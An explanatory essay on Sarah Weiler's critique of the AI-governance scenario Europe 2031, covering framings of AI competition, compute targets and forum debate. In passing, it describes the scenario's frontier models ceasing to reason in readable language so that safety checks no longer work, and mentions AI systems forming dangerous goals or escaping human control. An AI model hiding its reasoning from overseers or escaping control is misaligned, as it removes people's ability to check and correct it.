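# Sarah Weiler's critique of the framings used in AI governance research

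## Who Sarah Weiler is and which framings are in dispute

Sarah Weiler is a doctoral researcher at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow who studies how governments make foreign policy when the evidence does not settle what they should do. She also writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main public discussion site of effective altruism (EA). This movement uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, and it funds and staffs much of the work on risks from AI. In July 2026 she published a critique there of Europe 2031, a fictional scenario in which Europe declines because it lacks data centres and secure access to the most capable AI. The critique, *Europe 2031* (Weiler, 2026), shares the scenario's name and objects, among other things, to the assumption that the conflict over AI is between countries rather than between a few powerful companies and everybody else.

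Weiler was writing about one publication. Readers who apply her objections to AI governance research in general are making their own inference, though the assumptions she picked out have a history in the field. AI governance here means the study and practice of how people make decisions about AI, and through which institutions, rules and agreements.

A framing is the choice of which actors, risks and remedies a discussion treats as central. Writers often make that choice without stating it. For example, an American company might train and run AI models in a large data centre in Portugal. Data centres used for this purpose, and the chips in them, are usually called compute. An official in Lisbon may count the building as a national asset, because it stands on Portuguese soil and the government might keep it running in a crisis. A competition lawyer may see it as one more asset of a frontier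 AI company, one of the few firms, most of them in the United States, that build the most capable models. A safety researcher may see it as a source of risk and focus on which models the company trains there.

Even if they all agree on the number of chips and the size of the electricity bill, they will recommend different things (a subsidy, a merger review, an inspection) and commission different studies. Framings matter in policy research because a careful count of Europe's chips doesn't show whether counting chips was the right thing to do.

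### Competition and caution in earlier EA writing

The idea of AI as a contest was familiar in EA circles long before 2026. In a 2020 overview of the field for readers concerned with the very long term, Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, described several ways of picturing advanced AI: as one superintelligent agent, as a crowded ecology of many systems, or as a general purpose technology like electricity. The choice of picture affects what researchers work on. Someone who expects a superintelligence to emerge from a single laboratory will want to improve that laboratory's safety expertise and culture, while someone who expects a technology like electricity will study labour markets, surveillance and nuclear deterrence, where harm can occur without anyone being negligent or malicious. Dafoe called such harms structural risks and argued that the field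 needed to study them as well as misuse and accidents.

Races are a recurring theme in his account. He argued that if the companies or countries developing advanced AI believe that the winner takes all, each has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. They would also have an incentive to sacrifice anything else people value that does not help them win, such as privacy and relative equality.

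A reader objected that competition often improves safety, since parents pay extra for safe baby products and drivers for safe cars. The reader thought the problem with AI was the harm it may do to third parties. Dafoe replied with a more exact definition of competitive pressure, as the rate at which a developer's probability of winning rises with its own investment while its rival's investment stays fixed. If the outcome is mostly chance, or one side is too far behind to catch up, extra investment makes little difference and the pressure is close to zero. If the two are closely matched, the pressure can be high, and both sides move resources into winning and away from other things, including any part of safety that does not help them win. This can happen even when the danger falls only on the developer. Because every gain in one side's chances is a loss in the other's, the two together invest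 more in winning than would be best for them jointly.

That model fits two competing companies in California just as well as it fits the United States and China, so it cannot by itself justify a national framing.

In a 2023 piece about what governments could do, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the disagreement as one between a "competition" frame and a "caution" frame. In the competition frame, the important question is who leads when transformative AI arrives, because the leading country or company will make many of the crucial decisions. People who think this way may want more investment in AI in less authoritarian countries, or faster progress at laboratories they trust. In the caution frame, a furious race could leave everyone worse off, either because AI systems form dangerous goals of their own or because people rush to lock in their own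 power and values. People who hold this view may want to slow down, build trust between the major powers and discourage governments from investing heavily in AI research.

Karnofsky pointed out that an action that looks important in one frame often looks harmful in the other. He was drawn to both, but feared that people, and especially governments, would overrate competition by default. He therefore advised governments to avoid premature moves, including a push for more capable systems, and to hire people who could weigh both concerns. His main concrete suggestion was that they gather better intelligence on other countries' AI capabilities, partly so that they would not start racing against a rival that was not close.

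Another forum post from around that time listed nine standard frames for AI governance, each with its own precedents. Treating AI as a product with large side effects on others points to the safety record of aircraft and nuclear power, while treating it as an instrument of great power conflict points to early nuclear and space policy. The list also included consumer welfare, military technology and "political economy", which broadly covered the distribution of power and the economic effects of automation. The same policy can fit more than one frame. The post classed efforts to keep advanced chips from Chinese firms as preventing competitive dynamics, arguing that less competition makes safety measures easier to adopt. A Chinese official would probably class the same export controls as part of great power conflict.

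Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, made the sharpest earlier complaint about national framings when he wrote to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, about its August 2023 newsletter. The newsletter had described the US and China as competing for chips, and said "China" was smuggling chips, buying ones just under the legal performance limit and investing in a domestic industry. Sourbut asked who this "China" was, and whether one body had done all these things for one purpose. He argued that companies were the ones seeking chips and that they competed hardest with rivals in their own market, so Google cared more about Microsoft's supply than about Alibaba's. Meanwhile Nvidia, an American company, was working around American rules to sell more chips to Chinese customers. He worried that us-against-them language makes people think badly and closes off outcomes that would benefit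 both sides.

Sourbut tried several charitable readings of the sentence, such as that governments would eventually seize whatever their companies built, and found that each needed a premise the newsletter had not supplied. A reader agreed with much of this but thought he had gone too far in writing that nations were not meaningful players. Governments had imposed export controls and paid subsidies, and Taiwan's had put up half the starting capital of the chipmaker TSMC. Sourbut answered that he had meant something narrower, that governments had so far used coarse economic measures without steering AI development itself. That was a judgement about 2023, and his point about language does not depend on it remaining true.

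### Weiler's route to the dispute

Weiler worked on nuclear risk before she turned to these questions. An older copy of her forum profile places her in Innsbruck and lists her as a research analyst at the Joint Research Centre, apparently the European Commission's science service. In June 2022 she reported on a part-time fellowship spent studying how to reduce nuclear risk. She had been able to list goals and possible interventions, but could not connect them in a causal chain that she believed. In *A disentanglement project for the nuclear security cause area*, Weiler (2022) therefore turned to other people's reasoning and reconstructed the "nuclear risk world views" of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and the RAND Corporation. She learned a good deal about their goals from their websites, but not why they had ranked those goals as they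 had or which alternatives they had set aside. The three case studies are "fairly shallow", as she wrote, but the reasons and alternatives she could not find are the kind of information that a framing leaves out.

Weiler wrote a more combative essay during a second fellowship, in Cambridge that summer. She had met people in EA who held that a small nuclear war hardly mattered from a long-term perspective, and that effort should go into preventing or preparing for the worst wars. She argued instead for preventing any use of nuclear weapons in war. Part of her argument was that experts who call some nuclear wars "limited" or unimportant may make a first strike a little more likely, if norms help to restrain leaders and researchers' words help to shape those norms. She presented these steps as assumptions and did not measure any of them. She also disclosed that her aversion to the worst-case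 focus came before her arguments against it.

Weiler states her view of numerical estimates most clearly in the comments on that essay. A researcher who works on emergency food supplies had estimated the moral hazard of preparing for nuclear winter, meaning how far a backup plan might tempt states to keep larger arsenals. He reasoned that nuclear winter research had raised the perceived death toll about tenfold, while arsenals fell by about 20 per cent, which cut the potential damage by perhaps 10 per cent. He divided that 10 per cent by a rise of roughly 1,000 per cent to get an elasticity of 0.01, which implied a loss of about 1 per cent in the value of preparing. Weiler rejected nearly every step, writing that nobody had good grounds for attributing the fall in arsenals to the research, or for guessing what would have happened if states had prepared in the 1980s.

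Weiler doubts the use of figures for questions that nobody will ever resolve neatly, such as the full set of consequences of a first nuclear strike, where forecasters get no feedback to learn from. She accepted that forecasters do better on average when they use probabilities, and she accepted the same researcher's case for food resilience because its results were stark and held up when the inputs changed. She described her views as "quite unusual within the EA community". Her position is weakest on what to do instead. When a commenter pressed her on this, she answered that people should decide in full awareness of the unknowns, but she could not think of a test that would show whether people who do so decide better.

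Her work on China bears more directly on AI. The *China x AI Reference list* (2025), which she compiled with Gabriel Wagner, Saad Siddiqui and Sarah Godek, is an annotated guide to reading on Chinese AI policy, first published in February 2024 and last updated in June 2025. The compilers, none of them Chinese, warn readers to be careful with any claim that "China does X". They write that even the party-state is a collection of bodies and people with their own plans, which is close to Sourbut's complaint. The guide's section on race dynamics has a heading for influential works that assume an AI arms race and so help to spread the idea. These include *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that called for an American crash programme to compete with China, and the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*. The section also represents the other side by including a congressional committee's report on the Chinese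 company DeepSeek as a tool of spying and theft.

At Strathclyde, Weiler is asking whether "evidence-informed foreign policy" is possible and what it would look like. She plans to draw on academic and non-academic literature, analyse how foreign policy recommendations use evidence, and talk to practitioners.

In August and September 2026, after her reply to the scenario, Weiler and a small group of volunteers published four posts under the title *Has systemic change been neglected by EA?* They had worked on the sequence without funding for about three years. By systemic change they mean transforming a whole system by addressing the root cause of a problem, as opposed to improving its parts piecemeal. They assess such change by the criteria EA groups usually use to compare problems. They say it is important because removing lead from petrol and paint does more than treating people whom lead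 has already harmed. They rate it as moderately tractable, since systems are hard to predict, and as probably neglected within EA, though they admit low confidence on this last point. They also argue that its effects can last, while conceding that this is true of bad structural changes too. A changed rule can outlive the campaign that won it, whereas many one-off programmes stop working when their funding ends.

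Replying to a reader of the second post, *Systemic change what are we even talking about*, Weiler offered women's suffrage as an example of "addressing a root cause", but then found that she could not say exactly which problem it had removed. She granted that the phrase is ill-defined.

The group also tried to measure how far EA-adjacent organisations already think in this way. Raters read organisations' websites and scored them from 0 to 3 on 17 questions. The average score was 1.4 across the 16 organisations that received enough ratings for analysis. But agreement between raters was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.30 overall and 0.19 for the questions on root causes. The authors acknowledge this and decline to generalise. They are more reassured by the questionnaire's internal consistency, which was high at 0.90.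 This means that scores on different questions tended to rise and fall together, which could also happen if raters scored each organisation on a general impression. The survey therefore adds very little support to the claim of neglect, which rests mostly on the group's own experience.

AI is a small part of the sequence. The second post gives effective AI regulation and fossil fuel taxes as examples of measures that a few actors can block or delay when economic power is concentrated. The questionnaire gave higher scores to organisations that spread power more widely, a choice the authors disclose. Of the three groups of questions, those on power had the lowest average score, 0.97 out of 3.

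## The case that Europe 2031 makes for building data centres

Europe 2031, the scenario that Weiler answered, came out on 11 June 2026. Its first edition lists seven authors (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026), and an edition dated 29 June adds Maximilian Negele. Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos work at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that wants to prepare Europe for very powerful AI. Stan van Baarsen and Michiel Bakker co-wrote the Dutch national AI plan, Judith Dada is a venture capitalist who advises the German government, and the others come from AI policy research. The group writes on Europe 2031's *About* page (2026) that they worked mostly in their free time and took no money from the AI industry, though Bakker also works at Google DeepMind and members of the group have invested in European AI companies.

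*Europe 2031* takes its format from *AI 2027*, and the writer Tom Chivers turned the draft into a story of about 18,000 words. It is not meant as a prediction, and its exact dates are meant to matter less than whether this kind of future is plausible enough to take seriously. Negele told Jahangir (2026), in the podcast *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, that the team had first tried papers and conversations with policymakers, but nothing had a lasting effect. The story did, helped by an American order within days of publication that made Anthropic restrict its most advanced models.

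Europe 2031 follows Caroline Dubois, a young French official in the European Commission's trade department, and her friend Christian Vogt, a German who runs an AI start-up in San Francisco. The two characters are fictional, but everything else up to June 2026 really happened. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a cheap and capable model, and Caroline's colleagues conclude that Europe can catch up without vast data centres. Europe 2031 presents this as a mistake, because a company with more chips also finds ways to make its models more efficient faster.

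The events and companies in Europe 2031 are fictional from August 2026 onward. Atlas leads in America, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China. French and German leaders reject the drastic building programme their technical advisers want and choose a more popular plan, with €2 billion for a European research institute and a rule that critical public services must run only on European cloud and AI software by 2032. By March 2031, Europe can barely choose its own course. In an epilogue set in June 2034, Caroline, who has moved to New Mexico, tells an AI interviewer what Europe should have done.

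### How dependence turns into coercion

Europe 2031 expects AI to change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but within years. In its scenario, the American economy is growing at 3.8 per cent by August 2028 and the European one at 1.6 per cent, although European firms can still use mostly the same models. American companies own the models and the data centres, so they get the profits. Other American firms reorganise around AI within months, while European ones can't easily cut jobs and end up paying for both the software and the staff whose work it now does. More data centres would do little about slow adoption, for which Europe 2031 proposes labour reform.

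Helios stays about a year and a half behind the American leader. In 2023 that gap was one generation of models, but by 2028 progress is so fast that the same gap spans many generations. The American companies have swarms of AI agents that more than double the speed of their research, and Helios lacks the chips to do the same.

Europe might have relied on open models instead. In June 2027 Zimo publishes the weights of a powerful model, the numbers needed to run it. Criminals use it for a wave of ransomware, and the public bodies that had already switched to European suppliers have the weakest defences. The US and China then both restrict the open release of frontier models. Frederike Kaltheuner, a technology policy researcher who wrote a long critique of the scenario, noticed that much depends on this part of the story. If good open models stay available, a country that loses access to the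 best closed ones loses much less.

By May 2028 the world cannot make AI chips fast enough. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and ASML has raised its output only from 60 machines a year to 85. AI companies start to ration their best models and raise prices.

In April 2029 Washington starts rationing the scarce capacity with a rule that sorts countries into tiers. Close allies keep unrestricted access, but most of Europe falls into a middle tier of about 100 countries, which together may use no more than 25 per cent of any provider's frontier inference (running its best models for customers). European customers alone have been using nearly that much, so sharing it with some eighty other countries cuts their allocation by about half.

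The American companies complain about the rule to the White House only in private. In a normal market they would fight a rule that cut off so many customers, but here American buyers are waiting and the companies can also use spare capacity for their own research, so they lose almost nothing. The EU considers retaliating under its law against economic coercion, but tariffs on American cloud services would raise the price of what Europe is short of, and a milder package fails to win enough votes.

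The same reasoning applies to European law. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), Juijn argued that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, assumes that American providers will not want to lose the European market. If compute is so scarce that they can sell everything elsewhere, they have little reason to keep serving Europe on its terms. In the scenario, the leading models stop reasoning in readable language in August 2028, so many of the methods that safety researchers use to check them no longer work. Experts want the EU's AI Office to intervene, but it is already in proceedings against two American developers, and relations with Washington are too strained for another dispute.

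This is probably the strongest part of the case for readers who care more about regulation than about growth. But it depends on the shortage, because a company with spare capacity could not replace the revenue it would lose by leaving Europe.

After that, Atlas buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories, and France and southern Europe slide into a debt crisis. In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML and threatens to cut off all American AI if Europe refuses. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China, or refuse both and face punishment from each.

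By then Europe has lost most of its agency, meaning its ability to make and carry out its own decisions without coercion by other states or companies. Negele distinguishes competitiveness, which is how much value an economy creates, from sovereignty, which is whether somebody else can "pull the rug from under you", so Europe could be rich and still lack sovereignty.

### The forecast and the 15 per cent target

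Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) measures compute in gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity. It forecasts growth from about 30 GW worldwide at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Capacity used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold. The paper assumes that bottlenecks, mainly in EUV machines, will slow this to 1.25-fold by 2031. As a check, it estimates that the world will have about 700 EUV machines by then, which could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. If half of that went to AI, the result would be 390 to 430 GW, a little above the forecast of 370 GW.

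| Share of world AI compute | Mid-2026 | 2031, current policy | 2031, authors' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | about 5% | slightly above 5% | 15% |
| United States | about 80% | just under 70% | about 60% |
| China | about 11% | about 15% | about 13.5% |
| Rest of the world | about 4% | about 11% | slightly under 11% |

The 4 per cent is what remains after the other three shares. The American and Chinese figures in the last column reflect the losses of 9 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively, that Europe 2031 expects. Measuring in gigawatts also overstates China's share, because its chips need more power for the same work. Measured by performance, its present share is nearer 5 per cent.

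Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share of world capacity will stay flat while its capacity grows tenfold, from around 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. It adds up known and announced data centres, and acknowledges that some announced projects may never open while others are not yet public. The total is sensitive to a few large projects. A preview copy of the forecast had 17.5 GW, and nearly all of the difference is in France, whose share of European capacity rose from 24 to 37 per cent between the two versions. The present share is also rough. If world capacity grows 2.2-fold during 2026, it will reach about 66 GW, and Europe's 2 GW will be 3 per cent of that, not 5. Either way, Europe is far behind the United States.

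*Europe 2031* calls for a European share of 15 per cent by 2031 and, later, a share close to Europe's share of world GDP, which it puts at about 25 per cent. The 25 per cent comes from a list of continents' GDP at purchasing power parity, so it includes countries outside the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...*, reported in September that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed a similar target of 15 per cent by 2030. Chip production is already close to its limit, so *Europe 2031* assumes that a new data centre in Europe would take chips from elsewhere, mostly the United States, without changing the world total.

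Kaltheuner worked out what this means for electricity. Fifteen per cent of 370 GW is about 55 GW, and a year has 8,760 hours, so running that capacity all year would use:

55 GW × 8,760 hours = 481,800 GWh, or about 480 TWh

That is more than Germany's entire electricity consumption in 2024. Kaltheuner compares the 55 GW with the 2 GW that Europe has today, but Europe 2031 projects that capacity would reach 21 GW without any change of policy. The target would therefore add about 34 GW, or roughly 300 TWh a year if the data centres always ran at full power. That is still a very large amount for a continent that already has high energy prices and slow grid connections.

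### What the authors want Europe to do

Europe 2031 makes five recommendations in its summary. The first is to invest in data centres, and the energy and chips they need, on a scale unprecedented in peacetime Europe. European firms cannot do this alone, so Europe 2031 calls for partnerships with American providers, on terms that keep the data centres under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier models.

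Caroline explains the bargain in the epilogue. The big American cloud companies have money but are in a hurry, and opening a data centre one month sooner is worth billions to them. Europe could therefore offer them speed, by setting up special zones where permits take three months instead of two years and by reusing the sites of closed power plants, which already have grid connections. In return it would get machines "bolted to our floor".

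Negele described how these machines would give Europe leverage. If Washington moved to restrict access to models, a Europe with physical access to a lot of compute could in theory shut that compute down. Caroline thinks 15 or 20 per cent of the world's capacity would have served most European customers and been too much for Washington to risk losing. But a shutdown would also hurt those European customers, so the threat works only if Washington believes Europe would accept that harm.

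The European Commission notes in its proposal for a cloud and AI law, quoted by Science|Business, that the "sovereign" cloud services of American companies remain exposed to foreign law and possible disruption. Juijn would ideally have all the data centres European-owned and sustainably powered, but he no longer thinks that is feasible. He regards the American partnerships as an interim solution while Europe builds its own cloud industry.

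Europe 2031 also proposes a small coalition of middle powers, meaning influential states or blocs other than the leading rivals, here the United States and China. The Netherlands, Germany and France would join with countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea, all of which have something the AI industry needs. The story shows how hard this could be. When Washington forces the Dutch to stop selling older chipmaking machines to China in 2028, several EU governments are afraid of retaliation, and Japan and South Korea rely too heavily on American military support to help. The Dutch give way and get nothing in return. Europe 2031 recommends building the coalition before such a crisis, but its members would depend on American protection then too. It suggests that the coalition's most important role might be to mediate between the two rivals.

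The other recommendations require less electricity. Europe 2031 favours Danish-style labour rules, which let firms dismiss staff more easily but give dismissed workers income support and retraining. It recommends that Europe expand in robotics and industrial AI, and screen foreign investment in its manufacturers. It also says Europe urgently needs a positive vision of what AI can do for society, but does not try to provide one.

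The story barely covers biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. Juijn and colleagues take such risks seriously, and write that the worst cases could lead to human extinction. They left them out on purpose because they hold that Europe must keep its agency and leverage before it can do anything else, including reduce the risks of AI. They also expect a stronger Europe to make the arrival of advanced AI safer, given its record of defending fundamental rights. Negele told Jahangir that, on a practical level, too many strands would have spoiled the story, which he called a piece of agitprop. He would have liked to include more on the danger that a few technology oligarchs end up owning all the capital and compute.

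Near the end of the epilogue, the interviewer asks Caroline whether she ever thought Europe should hit the brakes. She says she would have pressed the button if there had been one. She thinks that with real leverage, Europe could perhaps have forced the United States and China to slow down, or at least to talk to each other.

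## Weiler's objections and the framings she proposes instead

Weiler starts her reply by agreeing with the scenario that EU institutions are too indifferent to AI, that the bureaucracy is extremely slow, and that people in authority wrongly dismiss good advice from junior colleagues. She thinks Europe 2031 may help change this. She was reluctant to write a critique because she shares the authors' frustration with European inaction and blames that inaction partly on "endless bickering". She knows a few of them, and she defended them when a commenter doubted their good faith.

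Weiler mainly criticises the scenario for presenting one risk and one group of remedies, which implies that these are the ones to care about. The risk is dependence on foreign AI, and the remedy is mainly to build data centres in Europe. One author confirmed to her that this was broadly the main message. She accepts that nobody can recommend a policy without value judgements and guesses about the facts, but objects to hiding them "underneath a well-written and captivating story". She would call such a publication harmful on balance if it closed off discussion.

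This charge applies more to the story than to the material around it. On Europe 2031's FAQ page, Juijn and colleagues admit that some of what they deliberately left out may be more pressing. An early copy of Europe 2031's compute forecast openly states the premise that a continent's compute increasingly determines its economic gains and geopolitical leverage. Juijn also discussed the drawbacks of American partnerships when he spoke to Science Business.

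Weiler acknowledged to a commenter that the supporting pages show more awareness of uncertainty, and a footnote to her post says the policy section of the summary fits well with her call for transparent argument. Her complaint therefore depends on a prediction that many readers will take in the story and skip the rest. That is plausible, but she has no figures on which parts people read.

### Two other stories

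To show that the choice of story was "a bit arbitrary", Weiler sketches two others that she considers just as plausible. In one, Europe builds data centres on a huge scale, weakens its own standards to do so and neglects global efforts to slow AI down. The leading companies are still American, so the United States has about as much power over Europe as before.

When a reader, David Mathers, asked what Weiler meant about standards, she replied that she had done no serious research on this and was expressing a general worry. She said that large industrial projects in Europe must meet strict environmental and labour rules, which add time and expense, so companies lobby to loosen them and present their private interest as a shared interest in competitiveness. She expects the same to happen with data centres, and perhaps with AI rules too.

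She could have made this point more strongly by citing the scenario itself. Juijn and colleagues want special zones with much faster permits, and The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* describes their plan as deregulating everything tied to data centre construction. Faster permits don't require weaker standards, since an office with more staff can apply the same rules more quickly, but the plan shows that the pressure she describes is real.

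In her other story, access to the newest models hardly matters. Advances at the frontier spread to cheaper replicas, as seems to be happening with Chinese models, so American export controls do much less damage to European industry and research than the scenario suggests.

Europe 2031 answers this one in its plot, where open models are restricted and being a year and a half behind becomes a growing disadvantage. Weiler's story would hold only if the lag shrank as progress sped up, or if an economy could do well enough with models several generations old. Either could be true, but she doesn't argue for either.

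Weiler's alternatives show that other futures are possible, but not that this scenario is wrong, and she says herself that it does not rest on "demonstrably false premises". A government deciding whether to build data centres needs some idea of how likely each future is and how bad it would be, and she doesn't rank them. Her alternatives do support the smaller claim that the authors should have explained why they expect their future rather than one of hers, though they partly did so for open models.

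Weiler thinks the choice was arbitrary but not random, because it followed from a worldview. In that worldview, as she describes it, the quick gains from deregulation matter more than slower damage to society and the environment. Competition is seen as inevitable and global cooperation as impossible, and even responsible actors are excused from resisting reckless development.

This is harsher than anything the authors say they believe, and it is hard to reconcile with the epilogue, where Caroline imagines Europe using its leverage to slow AI down. The authors seem to think Europe must gain leverage before it can get others to cooperate, which is different from believing that cooperation cannot work.

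People can oppose a race and still reinforce the idea of one. Weiler and her fellow compilers of the *China x AI Reference list* include *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) among the works that spread the idea of an arms race, although the paper argues against a crash programme to build superintelligence and favours mutual deterrence.

### The four assumptions

The most specific part of the post is a single paragraph in which Weiler names four assumptions behind the call for data centres.

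Weiler first says that the authors assume more data centres would make Europe more autonomous and immune to American coercion. She doubts this because the leading AI companies will stay in the United States, so the US government will keep its leverage even without a near-monopoly on compute. This is the best supported of her four points, although she gives it only part of a sentence. A data centre in Lisbon is of limited use to Portugal if an American company can withdraw the model that runs in it.

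But "immune" overstates what Juijn and colleagues claim. They hope that a threat to shut down the machines would make Washington hesitate. The early copy of Europe 2031's forecast gives the example of a continent with 50 per cent of the world's compute, which any company or country would "think twice" about cutting off. The example does little to show that the 15 per cent target would be enough.

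Weiler writes that the proposal makes sense only if one also assumes that new European data centres will not speed up AI development, or that faster development is nothing to worry about. She refers to "dire scenarios" in which models improve faster than society can adapt and safety researchers can build protections, but she does not estimate how much European demand would speed up development.

The authors clearly don't think the danger is negligible, so their case depends on the claim that total capacity would not change. Alex Petropoulos makes that claim in ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained*, arguing that the world can build only a limited number of data centres each year, so the choice is how many should be in the United States.

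If chips are the only bottleneck, he is right, and a data centre in Europe means one fewer elsewhere. But Caroline's bargain relies on American companies being willing to pay for speed. If they value speed because a company with a finished site can get chips that would otherwise go to a rival, the world total stays the same. If, however, chips are sitting unused for lack of buildings and electricity, quick European permits would bring more compute into use earlier, and Weiler's worry would be justified. She later lists this as an open question, which is probably right.

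Her third point is that the authors treat material assets as the only real instrument of power. In the post, she neither argues for this claim nor gives an example of another instrument. In the comments she mentions one, EU regulatory standards, and says that a building programme might undermine them.

Other writers have made this case in more detail. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warned that the EU could lose democratic oversight and its credibility in setting norms for others by turning towards deregulation. She also called for more investment and for Europe to have its own digital infrastructure, so she saw no need to choose between regulation and technological development.

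Leicht is more doubtful about rules in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI a very effective way to implement the law. But he expects that a frontier developer that finds any part of the Code too annoying will use its economic weight and help from the American government to avoid it.

Europe 2031 makes a related argument about European law, based on the shortage of compute. Weiler could have challenged this argument directly, but she calls it an assumption and passes over the part of the story that supports it.

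Lastly, Weiler objects that the scenario places the conflict between countries or blocs, when it may be between "power-amassing monopoly companies and everybody else". This is the most important of her four objections for AI governance. The post asserts it without argument, but she gives a reason in the comments. If rich American companies build and run the new European data centres, as the scenario proposes, the programme might give those companies still more power, even though it is meant to protect Europe from depending on them.

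Europe 2031 shows companies gaining power, as when Atlas buys up carmakers. But its recommendations would mostly move capacity from one territory to another, which does little to reduce the companies' share of that capacity.

Weiler's version is also too simple. In the scenario, Washington, rather than the companies, rations Europe's access. In the real order against Anthropic in June 2026, a government constrained one of the companies she worries about. It would be hard to explain that order without considering both governments and companies.

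### What Weiler would put at the centre

Weiler criticises the focus on frontier AI, but she wants researchers to give the leading companies at least as much attention as they do now, and to treat them as a source of the problem as well as suppliers whose products Europe needs to secure. Her overarching question is how to overcome the coordination problem of global AI governance, how to stop a few companies and their chief executives from gaining extreme power, and what Europe can do about both. In a coordination problem, everyone would gain from joint restraint, but each has a reason to go ahead alone.

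She also lists narrower questions that she would like people to argue about:

- How exactly would more compute secure European sovereignty, what would have to be true for that to work, and how uncertain is it?
- Does greater demand for data centres affect how fast AI improves?
- What other strategies could advance European values and interests?
- How can the EU help to reduce catastrophic risks from unsafe models?
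- How can it reduce the systemic risks of bringing AI into its own economy and society?
- What regulation and public action would these strategies require?
- How far do judgements about strategy depend on worldview, and which European political factions would support which strategy?

Weiler added the last question after a commenter raised the politics of the proposal. The first two are good research questions because evidence could change someone's mind about them. The overarching question is less neutral. By asking how to overcome the coordination problem, she assumes that people can, which is one of the points in dispute. She acknowledges in a footnote to one of her comments that she too speaks from a worldview, and that others should contest it.

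Weiler asks for alternative strategies but does not describe any. Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* offers some examples, including heavy investment in the science of AI safety, promotion of the EU's Code of Practice as a global safety baseline, and a partnership with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the Code. The partnership resembles the coalition of middle powers in Europe 2031. But the list also includes simpler digital rules and a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed research institute with enough compute to work at the frontier. Strategies "other than compute" may therefore still need a lot of compute, though they would give a public institution more control over it.

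To support the discussion, Weiler keeps a public spreadsheet of readings on the EU, AI and geopolitics, with a form for suggestions. She calls it very incomplete. She skimmed and added four articles that a critic of the scenario had recommended. They cover AI hype, the dismantling of EU rules, the limits of Europe's AI sovereignty and the politics of opposing data centres. They come from one side of the argument, and a collection meant to open up debate will need the other side too. Weiler seems to know this, since she asked in the comments how supporters of a large European building programme would respond.

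### A fire alarm or a fire-safety report

A reader posting as EffectiveAdvocate thought Weiler was judging the scenario by the wrong standard. A story is supposed to change minds and inspire action, the reader wrote, and "the fire alarm is not the same as the fire-safety report". The authors had also said that they were leaving out what Europe should do with its agency. The reader asked whether Weiler had seen more or less debate since the scenario appeared.

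Weiler largely agreed about the purpose of stories, but answered that they only do good alongside analysis, and that ill-considered action is worse than none. Whether it is worse depends on how much harm waiting does, and the authors believe waiting does Europe a great deal of harm.

Weiler had a better reply in her reading of the epilogue, which she thinks leaves readers with the message that Europe knows what it must do and should do it despite the political pain. The comparison with a fire alarm fails here because Caroline recommends a specific response as well as warning of danger. Weiler contrasts the scenario with *AI 2040*, a narrative project that she says makes more effort to show uncertainty and several possible futures.

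She accepted that the authors did not have to discuss at length what European agency is for, but argued that the means they chose affects other goals, whether or not they discuss those goals. Building data centres on this scale might speed up AI, strengthen American companies and weaken EU standards, and it would take money and attention from other responses. This is more persuasive than the complaint that the scenario covers only one risk, because authors who limit their subject are still responsible for the side effects of what they recommend.

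Weiler had no evidence that debate had shrunk. She replied that she was not in Brussels, had "a very poor sense" of what people there were discussing, and thought it too early to tell. She still worried because stories are known to distort policy debates, though she had not had time to find a reference. Even with one, she could not infer from the general point which way this story had moved the discussion.

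The public response since June 2026 gives little support to the fear that the scenario would silence objections. On 24 June, less than two weeks after the scenario came out and more than three weeks before Weiler's post, researchers at a conference on AI risks in Leuven rejected the data centre plan as contrary to Europe's real sources of leverage. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told The Parliament Magazine that Europe should not copy the American model "because of the safety consequences". Frederike Kaltheuner explained what the proposals would mean for electricity use and job protection. There was also a parody, *Brussels 2031*, about a continent that assesses every AI system and mitigates every risk.

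The scenario's remedy is also still under discussion. Aghion and Vestager's group proposes a similar target, though it may not have taken it from the scenario. Most of these responses concern whether Europe should build data centres and on what terms. They show active debate about the remedy, but provide much less evidence about whether policymakers have started to discuss the wider questions on Weiler's list.

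## Where Weiler and her readers part: compute, the race and regulation

Only a handful of people replied to Weiler on the forum, and two of them, posting as EffectiveAdvocate and pmanen, made most of the arguments. EffectiveAdvocate defended the scenario, while pmanen attacked it more sharply than Weiler had. Weiler told pmanen that she agreed with pmanen's position much more than with the scenario's, so her disagreement is mainly with EffectiveAdvocate. So few comments are weak evidence of what EA readers think in general, but events since June 2026 bear on much of what they argued about.

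### Compute on European soil

EffectiveAdvocate, a reader, argued that power concentration and international coordination matter a great deal, but that agency has to come first because Europe can do little about either without it. Losing control to a few foreign companies and states would itself concentrate power, so European leverage is partly a defence against what Weiler fears.

One reason to take this seriously, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, is that access to frontier AI often depends on chokepoints such as cloud platforms, chips and export controls. No single gatekeeper can easily withdraw people's choice to use writing, printing or email, but a government could decide carefully how to use AI and then lose the option.

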